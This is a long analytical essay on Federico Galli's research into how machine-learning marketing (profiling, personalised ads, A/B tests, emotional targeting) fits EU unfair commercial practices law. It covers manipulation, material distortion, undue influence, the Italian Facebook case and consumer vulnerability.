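# Federico Galli on Algorithmic Marketing and EU Unfair Commercial Practices Law

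## The research, the marketing practices it studies and the law it applies

European Union law forbids traders to mislead consumers, pressure them or otherwise unfairly distort their choices, mainly through the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (the Directive). Federico Galli, a legal scholar at the University of Bologna, asks whether that law still works when a company uses machine learning to decide whom to address, with what message, when and on what kind of page. Machine learning is software that derives its rules from past data instead of following rules written by an engineer. Galli examines the question in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Business and EU Law on Fair Trading* (2021), and a book, *Algorithmic Marketing and EU Law on Unfair Commercial Practices* (2022). He answers with a qualified yes, because the Directive's terms are broad enough to cover the new practices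 but they rest on an outdated picture of buyers and sellers. In his view, the concepts that most need rethinking are manipulation, which marks the point where influence becomes unlawful, and vulnerability, which determines who deserves extra protection.

Galli earned a law degree from Bologna in 2017 and then a joint doctorate from Bologna and the University of Luxembourg, where the degree is formally in computer science. His supervisors were Giovanni Sartor, who works on law and computing at Bologna, and Christoph Schommer, a computer scientist at Luxembourg. Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz of the European University Institute, who co-wrote an early book on the Directive, chaired the jury. According to his CV (2026), Galli is an assistant professor at Bologna and has worked on CLAUDETTE, which trains software to find potentially unfair clauses in online terms, and on CompuLaw, a project on making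 law computable.

### From thesis to book

Galli defended the thesis on 28 May 2021, and the book followed in August 2022. In the book, he replaced "algorithmic business", a phrase he had borrowed from the consultancy Gartner, with "algorithmic marketing", meaning the use of machine learning to profile consumers and to choose, write, time and adjust what they see. He also replaced "fair trading" with the Directive's term, "unfair commercial practices".

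The thesis has a chapter on chatbots and voice assistants that the book lacks. The publisher's description of the book still lists human-like interfaces that trigger emotional responses, so Galli probably merged the subject into the chapter on emotion. The book also discusses vulnerability (whom the law protects) before manipulation (what it protects them from), reversing the order in the thesis. The thesis ends with a six-page conclusion, which the book replaces with a full chapter, "EU Law on Fair Trading 2.0: A New Hope".

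In the introduction to his thesis, Galli predicted that "there will be no Artificial Intelligence Act" because he thought AI was too many different things for one statute. The European Commission proposed an act of that name in April 2021, a month before his defence, and Galli's abstract of the book lists it among the policies he analyses. The prediction was wrong, but his reasoning explains his method. He thinks lawyers should study what particular people do with a technology in a particular trade, and he chose marketing.

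### Four kinds of practice

Galli sorts algorithmic marketing into four practices and warns that they overlap. He relies heavily on what marketers say in industry reports, trade blogs and software companies' websites, which he checks against academic work. These sources are good evidence of what companies are trying to do, but weaker evidence that they succeed. Galli concedes that much of his material on the deliberate exploitation of consumers is anecdotal.

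**Data-driven surveillance** comes first because the other practices depend on the data it collects. A shop's website records what a customer buys and types, which pages she opens, how fast she scrolls, where her mouse rests and how long she is inactive. Cookies and tracking pixels send similar records to other companies, and data brokers sell more. Galli cites a 2020 report in which the Norwegian Consumer Council traced data from ten common apps to at least 135 outside companies in advertising and marketing.

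Profiling then takes two steps. A learning algorithm searches many customers' records for patterns, and the company applies those patterns to one person to infer something she never disclosed. In Galli's example, the algorithm finds that 18-year-old women in a certain suburb of Milan tend to like punk. Eve is 18 and lives there, so the company infers that she likes punk, although she has not mentioned music.

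Companies use such inferences to segment customers, build lookalike audiences and score individuals. A segment is a group of customers who resemble one another, and clustering software can find groups nobody would have thought to look for, such as mothers born in August who have two children and listen to Iron Maiden. To build a lookalike audience, software searches for strangers who share traits with known buyers, such as the five out of fifty visitors who signed up for a service. A score is a number assigned to each person, such as the probability that she will respond to an offer of a skiing holiday, the profit she is likely to bring over the years, or the risk that she is about to leave for a competitor.

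The best-known case is the American retailer Target. Target knew from its baby gift registry that certain customers were pregnant, and it trained a model on what those women bought. About 25 products, taken together, predicted pregnancy. They included less obvious clues than baby clothes, such as particular lotions, cotton balls and nutritional supplements, bought in certain quantities and at certain times. Target sent coupons for baby goods to women the model scored as likely to be pregnant. According to a much-repeated story, one father complained to Target about the coupons his daughter was getting, then found out that she was pregnant. The story doesn't show how often the model was right, but it illustrates how a retailer can infer a pregnancy from purchases as ordinary as soap.

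Galli also concludes from this that refusing consent does not protect a person from inferences made possible by other people's data. In his example, Alice refuses to share her data with a website, while Bob and Cassie agree. The company builds a model from Bob and Cassie's data and applies it to Alice. Galli goes a little far in suggesting that the company need have no contact with Alice, since a model can only classify her using some information about her. But very little is enough, such as the page she opened or the phone she used.

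**Predictive personalisation** puts the profile to use. In programmatic advertising, this happens while a web page loads. The site offers its advertising space to an exchange, often with some information about the visitor. Software acting for each advertiser estimates how likely the visitor is to click and bids on that basis. If a click is worth two euros to an advertiser and the estimated chance of a click is 1 in 200, the space is worth one cent to that advertiser. The highest bidder's ad appears. Some systems also assemble the ad on the spot. When EA Sports promoted an American football video game with Google, its mobile ads combined text, pictures and backgrounds to match what was happening in the game at that moment.

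Recommendation systems do similar work inside a company's own shop or app. Some compare items. At the music service Pandora, for example, staff labelled songs with more than 400 attributes so that the software could play listeners songs similar to those they had chosen. The more common kind compares customers. It uses what is in effect a huge table, with a row for every customer and a column for every product. Nearly all the cells are empty because no customer has tried more than a small fraction of the products, and the software fills them in using the rows of customers with similar records.

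Whole web pages can change in the same way, showing different visitors a different layout, picture or order of products. Galli quotes a handbook by Karl Wirth and Katie Sweet of Evergage, a company that sold software for this purpose. They advise that with the smoothest kind of personalisation, visitors "should not realise that what they are seeing is personalised".

Marketers defend these practices as a way to show people what is relevant to them, and Galli partly agrees. Good filtering saves people time, and a father of three may well prefer ads for minivans to ads for sports cars. But Galli objects that the company decides what counts as relevant when it chooses which metric to maximise. YouTube treated hours watched as a sign that viewers were happy, and a shop uses purchases in the same way. Customers get what they want only when it also raises the chosen metric.

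Shopkeepers have always arranged their shelves, and sales staff have always sized people up. Galli argues that online selling differs because people see a screen, unlike a salesman, as a tool they control. Online sellers can steer choices by continually rearranging what each person sees, based on data about that person, which the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls hypernudging. Galli describes an experiment that suggests people are poor at noticing such pressure. Researchers offered subjects protection against identity theft, describing it neutrally to some and in increasingly deceptive and manipulative terms to others. Four times as many accepted under the most aggressive version as under the neutral one, but even then subjects overwhelmingly reported that they had felt free to refuse.

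**Psychological and emotional profiling** adds a person's character and mood to the record. Software can infer personality traits from online behaviour, positive or negative opinions of a product from the wording of posts and reviews, and emotions from faces or voices. The marketer then tailors the appeal to that profile. An insurer might offer two neighbours the same policy at the same price, but show a picture of a burgled house to the one its software has classed as anxious and a cheerful line about saving money to the other.

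**Human-like assistants**, the last of the four, put a conversational character between company and customer. Someone who asks a smart speaker to order more coffee may hear one suggestion in a friendly voice, whereas a web page would have shown several brands. Galli compares such devices with older ways of selling in the home. People could keep the door shut on a travelling salesman, hang up on a telephone seller or mute television commercials, but a smart speaker is already in the home, installed by the customer for other reasons. Galli wrote this before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and assistants that can keep up an open-ended conversation fit his description better than those available at the time.

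### The feedback loop

Much of this technology depends on experiments on customers. The simplest is the A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and compares the results. Suppose an online shop is selling running shoes at a discount. Version A gives the price, and version B adds "Offer ends tonight". Of the 10,000 visitors who see each version, 300 click to buy on A and 360 on B. If the two versions worked equally well, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in fifty, so the shop switches to B.

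Each of those 360 clicks was both a sale and an observation in a study of what makes people buy. The words on the page were a sales practice aimed at the person who clicked, and the shop will apply the finding to its next visitor. Older market research mostly came before the campaign, with questionnaires and focus groups, and people knew when they were taking part. Here the shop does its research through the sales themselves. Such experiments are routine. Galli cites Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke, who wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in 2017 that Microsoft, Amazon, Booking.com, Facebook and Google each ran more than 10,000 a year.

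Software that uses a method called the contextual bandit can adjust what visitors see without waiting for a final result. It estimates how likely each kind of visitor is to click when shown each version of the page, and updates its estimates after every response. It usually shows each visitor the version with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another to keep learning. People on their phones late at night might end up seeing the deadline, while people at their desks in the morning might not. Nobody at the shop has to know why this works, or even that it is happening, so a court may be unable to find a person who decided to hurry tired shoppers.

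### What the Directive forbids

The Directive applies to any conduct by a trader that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers, before, during and after the purchase. It protects only consumers' economic interests and leaves taste, decency, health and safety to the member states. Within its field, member states may not give consumers less or more protection than the Directive provides.

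The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has three layers, and Galli points out that a court should work through them in the reverse of their order in the text. The first to check is the blacklist in Annex I, which names practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The original list had 31, and legislators have since added others. One entry covers traders who seek an immediate decision by falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time. If the shoe shop's discount will still be there tomorrow, the court can find the practice unfair without checking the other layers or requiring proof that the claim changed anybody's mind.

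If the offer really does end tonight, the court moves on to misleading and aggressive practices:

- A misleading action (Article 6) contains false information, or deceives the average consumer by its overall presentation even though every statement in it is correct. The deception must concern one of a list of matters, such as the price or the main features of the product.
- A misleading omission (Article 7) leaves out material information that the average consumer needs, in the context, to make an informed decision.
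- An aggressive practice (Article 8) significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. Article 9 lists what a court should weigh, including timing, abusive language and obstacles in the way of a customer who wants to leave.

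All three also require that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, the average consumer to take a transactional decision that she would not otherwise have taken. Transactional decisions cover whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product, or to use a contractual right.

The general clause in Article 5 covers the remaining practices. Under it, a practice is unfair only if it meets two conditions. First, it must be contrary to professional diligence, the standard of skill and care that a trader may reasonably be expected to show towards consumers in line with honest practice and good faith. Second, it must materially distort consumers' economic behaviour, or be likely to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. The main dispute over manipulation is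 whether this second condition can cover a system that shifts behaviour a little at a time.

Courts assess nearly all of this from the perspective of the average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The EU's Court of Justice set this standard in 1998, in a case about egg labelling. The Directive makes two exceptions. If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, the court considers the average member of that group. Under Article 5(3), the court takes the perspective of vulnerable consumers if the practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of an identifiable group that is especially susceptible to it because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could have foreseen this.

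Each member state decides which courts or public authorities enforce the Directive, and must provide for injunctions against unfair practices and for penalties that are effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Since 28 May 2022, an amendment has also entitled consumers to remedies such as compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract. The Court of Justice interprets the Directive but has had few chances to say what fairness requires. Galli counted 47 cases under the Directive up to 2020, of which 29 concerned the harmonisation of national laws and only four raised substantive questions of consumer protection. For online marketing, national authorities have relied on non-binding guidance from the European Commission.

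### Words that fit and assumptions that may not

Galli uses a distinction from Roger Brownsword, a British legal theorist who writes on regulation and technology, to explain what has gone wrong. Descriptive disconnection occurs when the words of a rule no longer match what it was meant to govern, as when a statute about letters has to be applied to e-mail. Normative disconnection occurs when the words still match, but the assumptions and values that justified the rule have come into doubt.

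Galli finds no descriptive disconnection in the Directive, because its definition of commercial practice already covers algorithmic marketing. Bidding for advertising space, ranking products, rearranging a web page, recommending coffee through a speaker and showing version B of the shoe page are all conduct directly connected with selling. A new definition would therefore add little.

The Directive relies mainly on information to protect consumers, assuming that those who have the facts will choose well. That made sense when the trader's advantage was knowing more about the product. Now the trader may also know a good deal about the buyer, including things she has told nobody, and giving her more facts about the product does not remove that advantage. The average-consumer standard suits a message that many people see in the same form, and it is not obvious how to apply it when software picks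 a version for each visitor. Professional diligence refers to honest practice in the trader's field, but Galli, following Micklitz, finds that the EU never created a way to define honest practice and gave consumer associations no formal part in writing the industry codes that might have defined it. The diligence condition therefore has almost no content, and Article 5 depends mostly on whether a practice distorts consumers' behaviour.

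Some of these problems are older than machine learning. Rossella Incardona and Cristina Poncibò argued in 2007, the year the Directive's rules began to apply, that real people do not decide as the average consumer does. Behavioural economists had made the same criticism of the rational buyer for decades. This mismatch existed from the Directive's first day and has little to do with algorithms. Galli's argument is stronger when it turns to traders, because a shopkeeper in 2005 could guess at the weaknesses of customers in general, while the shoe shop can test each visitor for them and keep the results.

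## Manipulation: when personalised marketing unfairly distorts a choice

Suppose the shoe shop wants to sell a pair to a runner browsing late at night. It can persuade her by saying, truthfully, that these soles outlast those of cheaper shoes. It can deceive her by inventing a deadline, or coerce her by refusing to refund an earlier order unless she buys. Or it can exploit a weakness by waiting for the hour when its records show she tends to buy without thinking, and sending her an accurate offer then. In his thesis, Galli asks whether EU law can deal with cases like the last one.

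Galli draws on several definitions of manipulation. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar known for his work on nudging, calls an influence manipulative when it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He deliberately leaves "sufficiently" vague. Subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative because it bypasses deliberation, while a reminder usually is not. Framing a question to get the desired answer falls somewhere in between. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), add that the manipulator exploits a weakness in someone's thinking or feelings and keeps the influence hidden. They distinguish manipulation from coercion, which removes acceptable options, and from deception, which plants a false belief. The midnight offer is probably manipulative under both definitions. If the shop explained why the offer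 came at midnight, the influence would no longer be hidden, but the runner might be just as tired.

Ryan Calo, another American legal scholar, applied the idea to whole markets in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014). He predicted that companies would be able to discover and exploit the limits of each consumer's ability to pursue her own interests. Galli doubts that competition would correct this. He cites the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who argue that companies that don't exploit their customers' biases lose business to those that do. He adds that a competitor may never find out that a personalised page has steered a customer away.

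Galli uses "manipulation" in a legal sense, for whatever EU law treats as an unfair distortion of consumers' economic behaviour, including deception and coercion. This lets him avoid the philosophical dispute over the definitions above, but it also means that the midnight offer counts as manipulation only if the Directive can be read to cover it.

### Regulated autonomy

Galli uses the idea of "regulated autonomy" to answer the objection that it could be called paternalistic for a court to care when an offer came if the runner wanted the shoes. The term is how Guido Comparato and Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz describe private autonomy in EU law. National contract law traditionally treats buyer and seller as equals and leaves them to bargain. The EU legislates to build a single market, which works only if consumers can make informed and free choices. It therefore lets traders sell across borders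 under one set of rules, but limits that freedom so that consumers can exercise theirs. On this view, a judge who bans a manipulative practice protects how people choose and doesn't have to decide whether the runner should have new shoes.

Galli admits that protecting a weaker party always involves some paternalism. This answer justifies a general rule, but it is less convincing when a customer is delighted with her purchase. To condemn the offer, a court would have to find her choice defective even though she sees nothing wrong with it.

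Regulated autonomy also protects people only as market participants, since the Directive covers influence only when it affects a transactional decision. The EU's Court of Justice has read that term broadly, to include the decision to enter a shop, and the European Commission's guidance includes clicking through a website because of a commercial offer. A Berlin court has included agreeing to the use of one's data for personalised advertising. Galli still sees a gap for marketing that promotes a brand without offering anything for sale. A shoe company might show the runner articles about marathon training for a year, then sell her a pair with one honest advertisement. The articles may have influenced her more than the advertisement, but it is unclear whether the Directive covers them.

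### Would Jane have bought the cosmetics anyway?

Galli's main argument concerns material distortion, the second condition of the general clause. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A court has to compare what the consumer did with what she would have done without the practice.
2. Personalised marketing shows people what software predicts they will want.
3. If someone then buys the product, she may have wanted it already, or the marketing may have made her want it.
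4. Arguably only she can tell which, so a court has little to go on.

Galli concludes that the concept of material distortion is "mostly meaningless" when applied to algorithmic marketing.

Galli begins with an easy case, in which a devout Catholic sees an appeal for donations to the Church and gives money. She was probably inclined to give anyway, so a court would find no distortion. In a harder case, Jane buys garden plants, and the software has detected that keen gardeners tend to buy beauty products on Friday afternoons. It shows her an advertisement for organic cosmetics, and she spends 20 euros. Jane had shown no interest in cosmetics, but the correlation is some evidence that she might have bought them anyway. The Directive also disregards negligible effects, and 20 euros may be negligible for Jane, although the same system may be selling to millions of people.

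In Galli's view, the drafters of the Directive imagined a consumer who already prefers a product and a trader who diverts her from it. In *Commercial manipulation in the time of AI*, Galli (2019) put the contrast more strongly, arguing that preferences no longer exist before the interaction because the business engineers them through its algorithm. But if the company created Jane's wish for cosmetics, the comparison becomes easy, because she would have kept her money without the advertisement.

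Even that would not make the advertisement unlawful. Every successful advertisement leads somebody to buy something they would not otherwise have bought, and the Directive's preamble accepts ordinary advertising that influences people without impairing their ability to decide. The harder question is therefore whether the trader impaired Jane's judgement, which Galli addresses less than what she would have done otherwise.

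A court also doesn't have to reconstruct Jane's Friday afternoon, because the Directive requires only that a practice be likely to distort behaviour. Galli replies that this test excludes very little, since personalisation works by probabilities and all of it could distort someone's behaviour. But a court can investigate how likely the effect is. When a trader targets a group, the court can also consider the group's average member, here a keen gardener on a Friday. Anne-Lise Sibony, a scholar of EU law and behavioural science, objects that the average-consumer test assumes a single typical person, while marketers now try to divide the audience. The groups may well be small and change by the hour, but the trader's records should show whom the software chose and on what basis.

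Those records may also contain the missing comparison. To find out whether an advertisement works, companies often withhold it from a random sample of its target audience. Suppose 120 out of 10,000 gardeners who see the cosmetics advertisement buy the product, compared with 40 out of 10,000 who don't see it. Then about 80 of the 120 sales are due to the advertisement. Jane's purchase is probably one of those 80, though nobody can say for certain.

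A different experiment would help to show whether the trader impaired customers' judgement. In the shoe shop's test, the two pages differed only in the deadline, so the roughly 60 extra clicks came from the added time pressure. These figures are useful evidence if the deadline was real, but the court doesn't need them if it was false.

These figures are not conclusive. According to the Directive's preamble, which the Court of Justice of the European Union quoted in *Wind Tre* (2018), the average-consumer test "is not a statistical test", so national courts must decide for themselves how a typical consumer would react. The shop could argue that the typical visitor ignored the deadline, since more than 9,600 of the 10,000 people who saw it left without clicking to buy, but this defence is weak because a false price in a newspaper is unlawful even though it doesn't sway most readers either.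 However, a judge can infer from a false price that interested readers will be misled. When the advertisement is accurate and only its timing is suspect, the judge has no false claim on which to base that inference and depends much more on the trader's figures.

### How much difference targeting makes

Galli's argument would matter much less if personalisation barely changed what people do. The best-known field evidence from advertising is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), by Sandra Matz and colleagues. In one experiment, they advertised a beauty retailer on Facebook to women whose "likes" suggested that they were extraverted or introverted. Advertisements that matched a woman's personality led to about 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. But the campaign reached about 3.1 million people and produced only 390 purchases. If the matched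 and mismatched audiences were equally large, matching added about 80 sales among 1.5 million people. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson pointed out in 2018 that Facebook's software had influenced who saw which advertisement, so some of the difference in purchases may have come from differences between the audiences.

Two studies from 2025 tested how persuasive AI systems are in conversation, though on public issues rather than products. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some of the opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. GPT-4 was about as persuasive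 as people when it didn't have the facts.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller effect from personalisation in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, which tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point to the average change in opinion, while training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive. This study deserves more weight because of its size and its range of models and issues. It suggests that a company may gain more by optimising its message for everyone than by fitting it to each person. If so, the constant experiments Galli describes deserve at least as much attention as the profiles.

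None of these experiments tested offers timed to a customer's mood, the practice that worries Galli most. The 2025 systems are also already old. A shop assistant that talks to the same customer for months has far more chances to learn than a system that debates her once.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

A trader can materially distort a consumer's choice without intending to, because the test is the practice and its likely effect. The Directive defines material distortion as using a practice "to" impair a consumer's ability to decide, which might suggest that intent is required. Most scholars reject that reading, and Galli notes that the Court of Justice also rejected it in a case about a Hungarian cable company.

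Galli thinks machine learning reopens the question. He takes an example from the American legal scholar Lauren Willis, in which the software running a shop's checkout page is set to increase the use of an expensive form of credit. It detects that customers with a certain typing pattern take the credit more often if a button slides down the screen at a particular moment. The pattern is typical of drunk people. The shop is therefore exploiting drunk customers, although the software has no data on drunkenness and nobody at the shop decided to do this or knows about it. Galli calls such systems amoral, because they select whatever works and have no concept of unfairness.

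The shop's ignorance does not necessarily protect it under the general clause, because the court does not have to find a guilty mind. Ignorance could matter more if the authority alleged an aggressive practice, because one factor is whether the trader exploited a misfortune or other serious circumstance "of which the trader is aware". The shop could say that it knew about a typing pattern and a sales figure, but not about alcohol. If courts accepted that, traders would have a reason not to look into why their software works.

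### Does soft steering apply pressure?

Soft steering probably counts as aggressive, if at all, only as undue influence, which requires pressure. Eliza Mik, who writes on contract law and technology, argues that undue influence has no practical relevance here because algorithmic practices clearly apply no pressure. Sibony also thinks it leaves out soft forms of influence. For example, a customer who sees one product listed first faces no threat and can scroll down.

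Galli replies that the Directive does not define pressure and that a dictionary definition includes strong persuasion. His better argument is that freedom requires both an opportunity to choose and the ability to use it. A customer could scroll down, but that opportunity may be worth little if the seller has designed the page around the habits that stop her from scrolling. Galli also cites a 2012 judgment on fake prize notices, in which the Court of Justice recognised that traders can exploit the thrill of winning to induce a decision that isn't always rational. But fake prizes are on the blacklist, so the judges did not have to decide whether there was pressure.

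*Wind Tre* gives Galli only limited support. Two Italian phone companies sold SIM cards with internet and voicemail services already switched on, without telling buyers about the services or their cost, and charged customers who did not switch them off. The Court held that this was an aggressive practice under the blacklist's ban on demanding payment for products nobody ordered, so it did not have to decide whether a default setting is a form of pressure. Its Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, had argued that aggression requires active conduct by the trader (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2018).

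The Court did discuss pressure in *Orange Polska*, decided on 12 June 2019. (The thesis gives the case number as C-123/16 P, but the correct number is C-628/17, as the Official Journal of the European Union (2019) confirms.) A courier brought customers a telephone contract and asked them to decide on the spot. As the blog post *ECJ in Orange Polska* (2019) explains, the judges described undue influence as pressure that actively forces the consumer's will, even if the conduct is otherwise lawful. Asking for a signature in the courier's presence was not aggressive in itself, but it might become so if the courier also did something that made the customer uncomfortable and confused her thinking, such as warning that she would get worse terms if she delayed, or that his employer might give him a bad assessment if she refused.

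Simply putting a product at the top of a page is unlikely to meet this demanding standard. But the warning about worse terms resembles "Offer ends tonight". If a shop's software learned to show that line to people who were too tired to think clearly, an authority could argue that this was undue influence, although it is easier to close a web page than to send away a courier at the door.

### The Italian Facebook case

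Galli's main practical example of soft steering as undue influence is a decision against Facebook by Italy's competition authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (2018). The authority fined the company 10 million euros, 5 million for each of two practices.

The authority classed the first as misleading. Facebook's sign-up page promised that the service was free and always would be, but did not say as clearly that the company would collect users' data for commercial purposes. The authority classed the second, which affected existing users, as aggressive. Facebook had switched on by default a setting that let it exchange data with other companies' websites and apps. It warned users who considered switching the setting off that they would lose important functions, and the authority found that these warnings exaggerated the consequences. The authority held that the default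 and the warnings together amounted to undue influence.

In January 2020, the regional administrative court in Rome upheld the misleading finding and its 5-million-euro fine, but annulled the aggressive finding and the other 5-million-euro fine. Galli writes that the court confirmed the decision, which is true only of the misleading finding. Facebook and the authority both appealed, and Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato (2021), dismissed both appeals on 29 March 2021, two months before Galli defended his thesis.

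The judges rejected Facebook's arguments that a service without a price falls outside consumer law and that data protection law alone should apply. On the second practice, they held that a lack of information is not enough to make a practice aggressive. The trader's conduct must manipulate or numb the user's will to the point of forcing her behaviour. Facebook's default had not done that, because it transferred no data by itself and users still had to take several steps before connecting an app.

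The annulment deprives Galli of his best precedent, but it doesn't show that soft steering can never be aggressive. The judges focused on the default setting and said little about the exaggerated warnings, which came closer to pressure. Their remark about numbing the will could also fit a practice that involves no threat. The finding that Facebook's practice was misleading has had more lasting consequences. Blitz Quotidiano reported that Facebook was later fined a further 7 million euros after failing to publish the correction the authority had ordered.

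### Alice and the leather jacket

Galli's most difficult example is about emotion. Alice is 18 and has spent the week reading about diets and about depression linked to being overweight. Friends invite her to a bar on Saturday night, and she comes home anxious about what to wear. When she opens Facebook, she sees a black leather jacket with a 30% discount, instant shipping and the words "Ready for the night?" She spends her week's pocket money on it.

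EU law has mostly dealt with emotion in the advertisement itself, such as humour, music or sexual imagery, and has expected consumers to pick out the facts. This advertisement has little emotional content. It influences Alice by reaching her when she is anxious. If the discount is genuine, nothing in the advertisement is misleading.

To prove aggression, an authority would first have to show that the seller had power over Alice, perhaps by pointing to what the seller's systems could infer about her. It would then have to show pressure, but a cheerful question under a picture of a jacket is milder than the courier's warnings in *Orange Polska*. The authority could also argue that the seller exploited a serious circumstance in her life. Lawyers usually take that to mean something like bereavement or illness, though Galli would extend it to passing moments of weakness. Nerves about a night out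 would hardly qualify, but signs of depression might. Even then, the seller could answer that it knew only that Alice was likely to buy.

The general clause offers a better route because it requires neither pressure nor awareness. Galli suggests that exploiting what a trader knows about a customer's emotions could breach professional diligence. The authority would still have to show that the practice was likely to distort the customer's decision, and the seller's records could help. If the jacket sold no better to anxious young women on a Saturday evening than to similar customers at other times, it would be hard to say that the timing had distorted their decisions. If it sold much better, the authority could look at returns. EU law generally allows people to return online purchases within 14 days, so an unusually high number of returned jackets would suggest that many buyers had not really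 wanted one.

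## Vulnerability: who needs protection when anyone can be targeted

Alice was 18 and anxious when she bought the leather jacket, but she would probably not count as a vulnerable consumer under the Directive. A court normally asks how a practice would affect the average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably careful. This standard partly prescribes how people should shop, so a practice can be lawful even though it influences some who shop less carefully. Under Article 5(3), a court can instead consider the average member of a vulnerable group if the group is clearly identifiable, its vulnerability comes from a listed trait (mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity), the trader could reasonably have foreseen that vulnerability, and the practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour.

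The word "only" is probably the biggest obstacle. The jacket advertisement may work as well on an anxious woman of 30 as on a teenager, and on a literal reading, that is enough for the average-consumer standard to apply again. Credulity raises the opposite problem, because almost anyone can be credulous about something. Lawyers also disagree about whether the list of traits is closed.

A group that meets all four conditions gains only limited protection. Helberger, Sax and colleagues point out in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022) that aiming a message at vulnerable people is not in itself unfair, apart from a blacklisted practice concerning children. The court only judges the message from their position. Galli found in his thesis that nobody had yet asked the Court of Justice to interpret Article 5(3). The closest case was from 1989, long before the Directive, when the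 Court allowed France to restrict doorstep sales of educational material because people trying to catch up on their schooling were particularly vulnerable.

### A group whose members don't know they belong

Galli moves away from fixed groups in three steps. The first concerns how software forms groups. Teenagers know they are teenagers, and other people treat them as such, but clustering software can group people by any pattern in their records. Galli imagines a cluster of overweight men, aged 28 to 32 or 54, who smoke, drive used cars and live in areas with below-median incomes. None of them knows the cluster exists, and even the company's analysts may be unable to explain why the software grouped them.

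Galli doesn't say what anyone is selling to these men. Suppose a lender's software finds that they are unusually likely to accept an expensive loan. Their case under Article 5(3) would probably fail because they lack the listed traits. Being 30 does not make someone vulnerable, and driving a used car is not an infirmity, although a lawyer might try to argue that obesity is. The case would probably also fail because the offer works on some people outside the cluster.

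The other two conditions are less of an obstacle than Galli suggests. The Directive doesn't require members to recognise themselves as a group, and the lender has a list of them. The lender can also see how often they accept, even if it doesn't know why, so it could arguably foresee the effect.

The men might not need Article 5(3). If the lender directs the offer at them, the court can apply the Directive's separate rule on targeted groups, which considers the group's average member and requires no infirmity or credulity. The example therefore shows that Article 5(3) is poorly suited to groups created from data, but that the Directive as a whole works somewhat better for them. The court would still find it difficult to decide how careful the average member of such a group is, particularly if the software has rearranged the clusters by the time the case is heard.

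### Weaknesses that everyone has, and the search for them

The second step concerns biases and emotions, which affect nearly everyone. People put off decisions, feel losses more strongly than gains and judge a price against the first number they see. Galli argues that all consumers may therefore become vulnerable, depending on their situation and how a seller presents the choice. He accepts that education makes a difference. Cass Sunstein would notice an advertisement that urged him to follow the crowd, while someone who had never read about such biases might not.

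Of the three steps, this one depends least on algorithms. A biased choice can also still be a good one. For example, someone who renews her insurance out of inertia may already have the best policy.

The third step depends much more on the technology. A company that constantly tests its pages looks for whatever makes each person respond, and the software doesn't distinguish between a preference and a weakness. Galli takes an example from Ryan Calo. A consumer acts sensibly most of the time but weakens after a long day, when she is making her hundredth decision. A company could count the decisions she makes on her phone and hold back its offer until then. Her tiredness becomes a commercial opportunity only because the company can detect and act on it, and the longer she uses the service, the more such moments the company can find. Galli argues that the market itself produces vulnerability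 in this sense.

Galli concludes that vulnerability is the norm among online consumers and that Article 5(3), which treats it as an exception, is the wrong provision to rely on for protection. He argues that the law should focus on when traders use technology to exploit weaknesses rather than on who has them. But this creates a problem for his argument, because without Article 5(3), protection against practices not on the blacklist still depends on the test of material distortion, which he had already dismissed as mostly meaningless in this context. This may be why he ends by looking to professional diligence for new duties on traders.

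### What Galli shares with Helberger and Micklitz

Much of this account had already appeared in *EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (Helberger, Lynskey and colleagues, 2021), a report that the European consumer organisation BEUC published in March 2021, two months before Galli defended his thesis. Natali Helberger, a professor of law and digital technology in Amsterdam, wrote the part on vulnerability with Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz, who chaired Galli's jury, and two other researchers. They define digital vulnerability as a universal state of defencelessness against imbalances of power, which arise from automated selling, the data that sellers hold and the design of online marketplaces.

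Several passages in Galli's chapter match the report almost word for word, including one on human rights cases and one with the claim that the vulnerable consumer is no longer the exception. Credit for the main idea therefore belongs to the report, and before it to Calo and Martha Fineman, an American legal theorist who argues that vulnerability is part of having a body. Galli's own contribution seems to be mainly the argument about clusters. He also organises the subject around the causes of vulnerability listed in a 2016 European Commission study, which he applies to machine learning in more detail.

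Helberger and colleagues are clearer than Galli about what "everyone is vulnerable" means. They distinguish dispositional vulnerability, the potential for harm, from occurrent vulnerability, where that potential has become real. If a company has recorded which sales tactics work on each customer, all its customers are dispositionally vulnerable, even if the company never uses the records. Once the company uses them, a customer who understands how the website works may resist better than one who doesn't. Galli also writes of a potential that can materialise in different ways, but he doesn't develop the distinction.

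### Three objections

Alyson Cole, a political theorist, objects that a category covering everybody hides the people who most need help. Galli quotes her early in his chapter and cites research showing that older people search for less information and are less likely to switch brands. But his conclusion that courts should stop asking who is vulnerable doesn't really answer her. The distinction between potential and actual vulnerability is a better reply, since it allows for large differences in risk, but an authority with a small staff still couldn't use it to decide whose complaints to investigate first.

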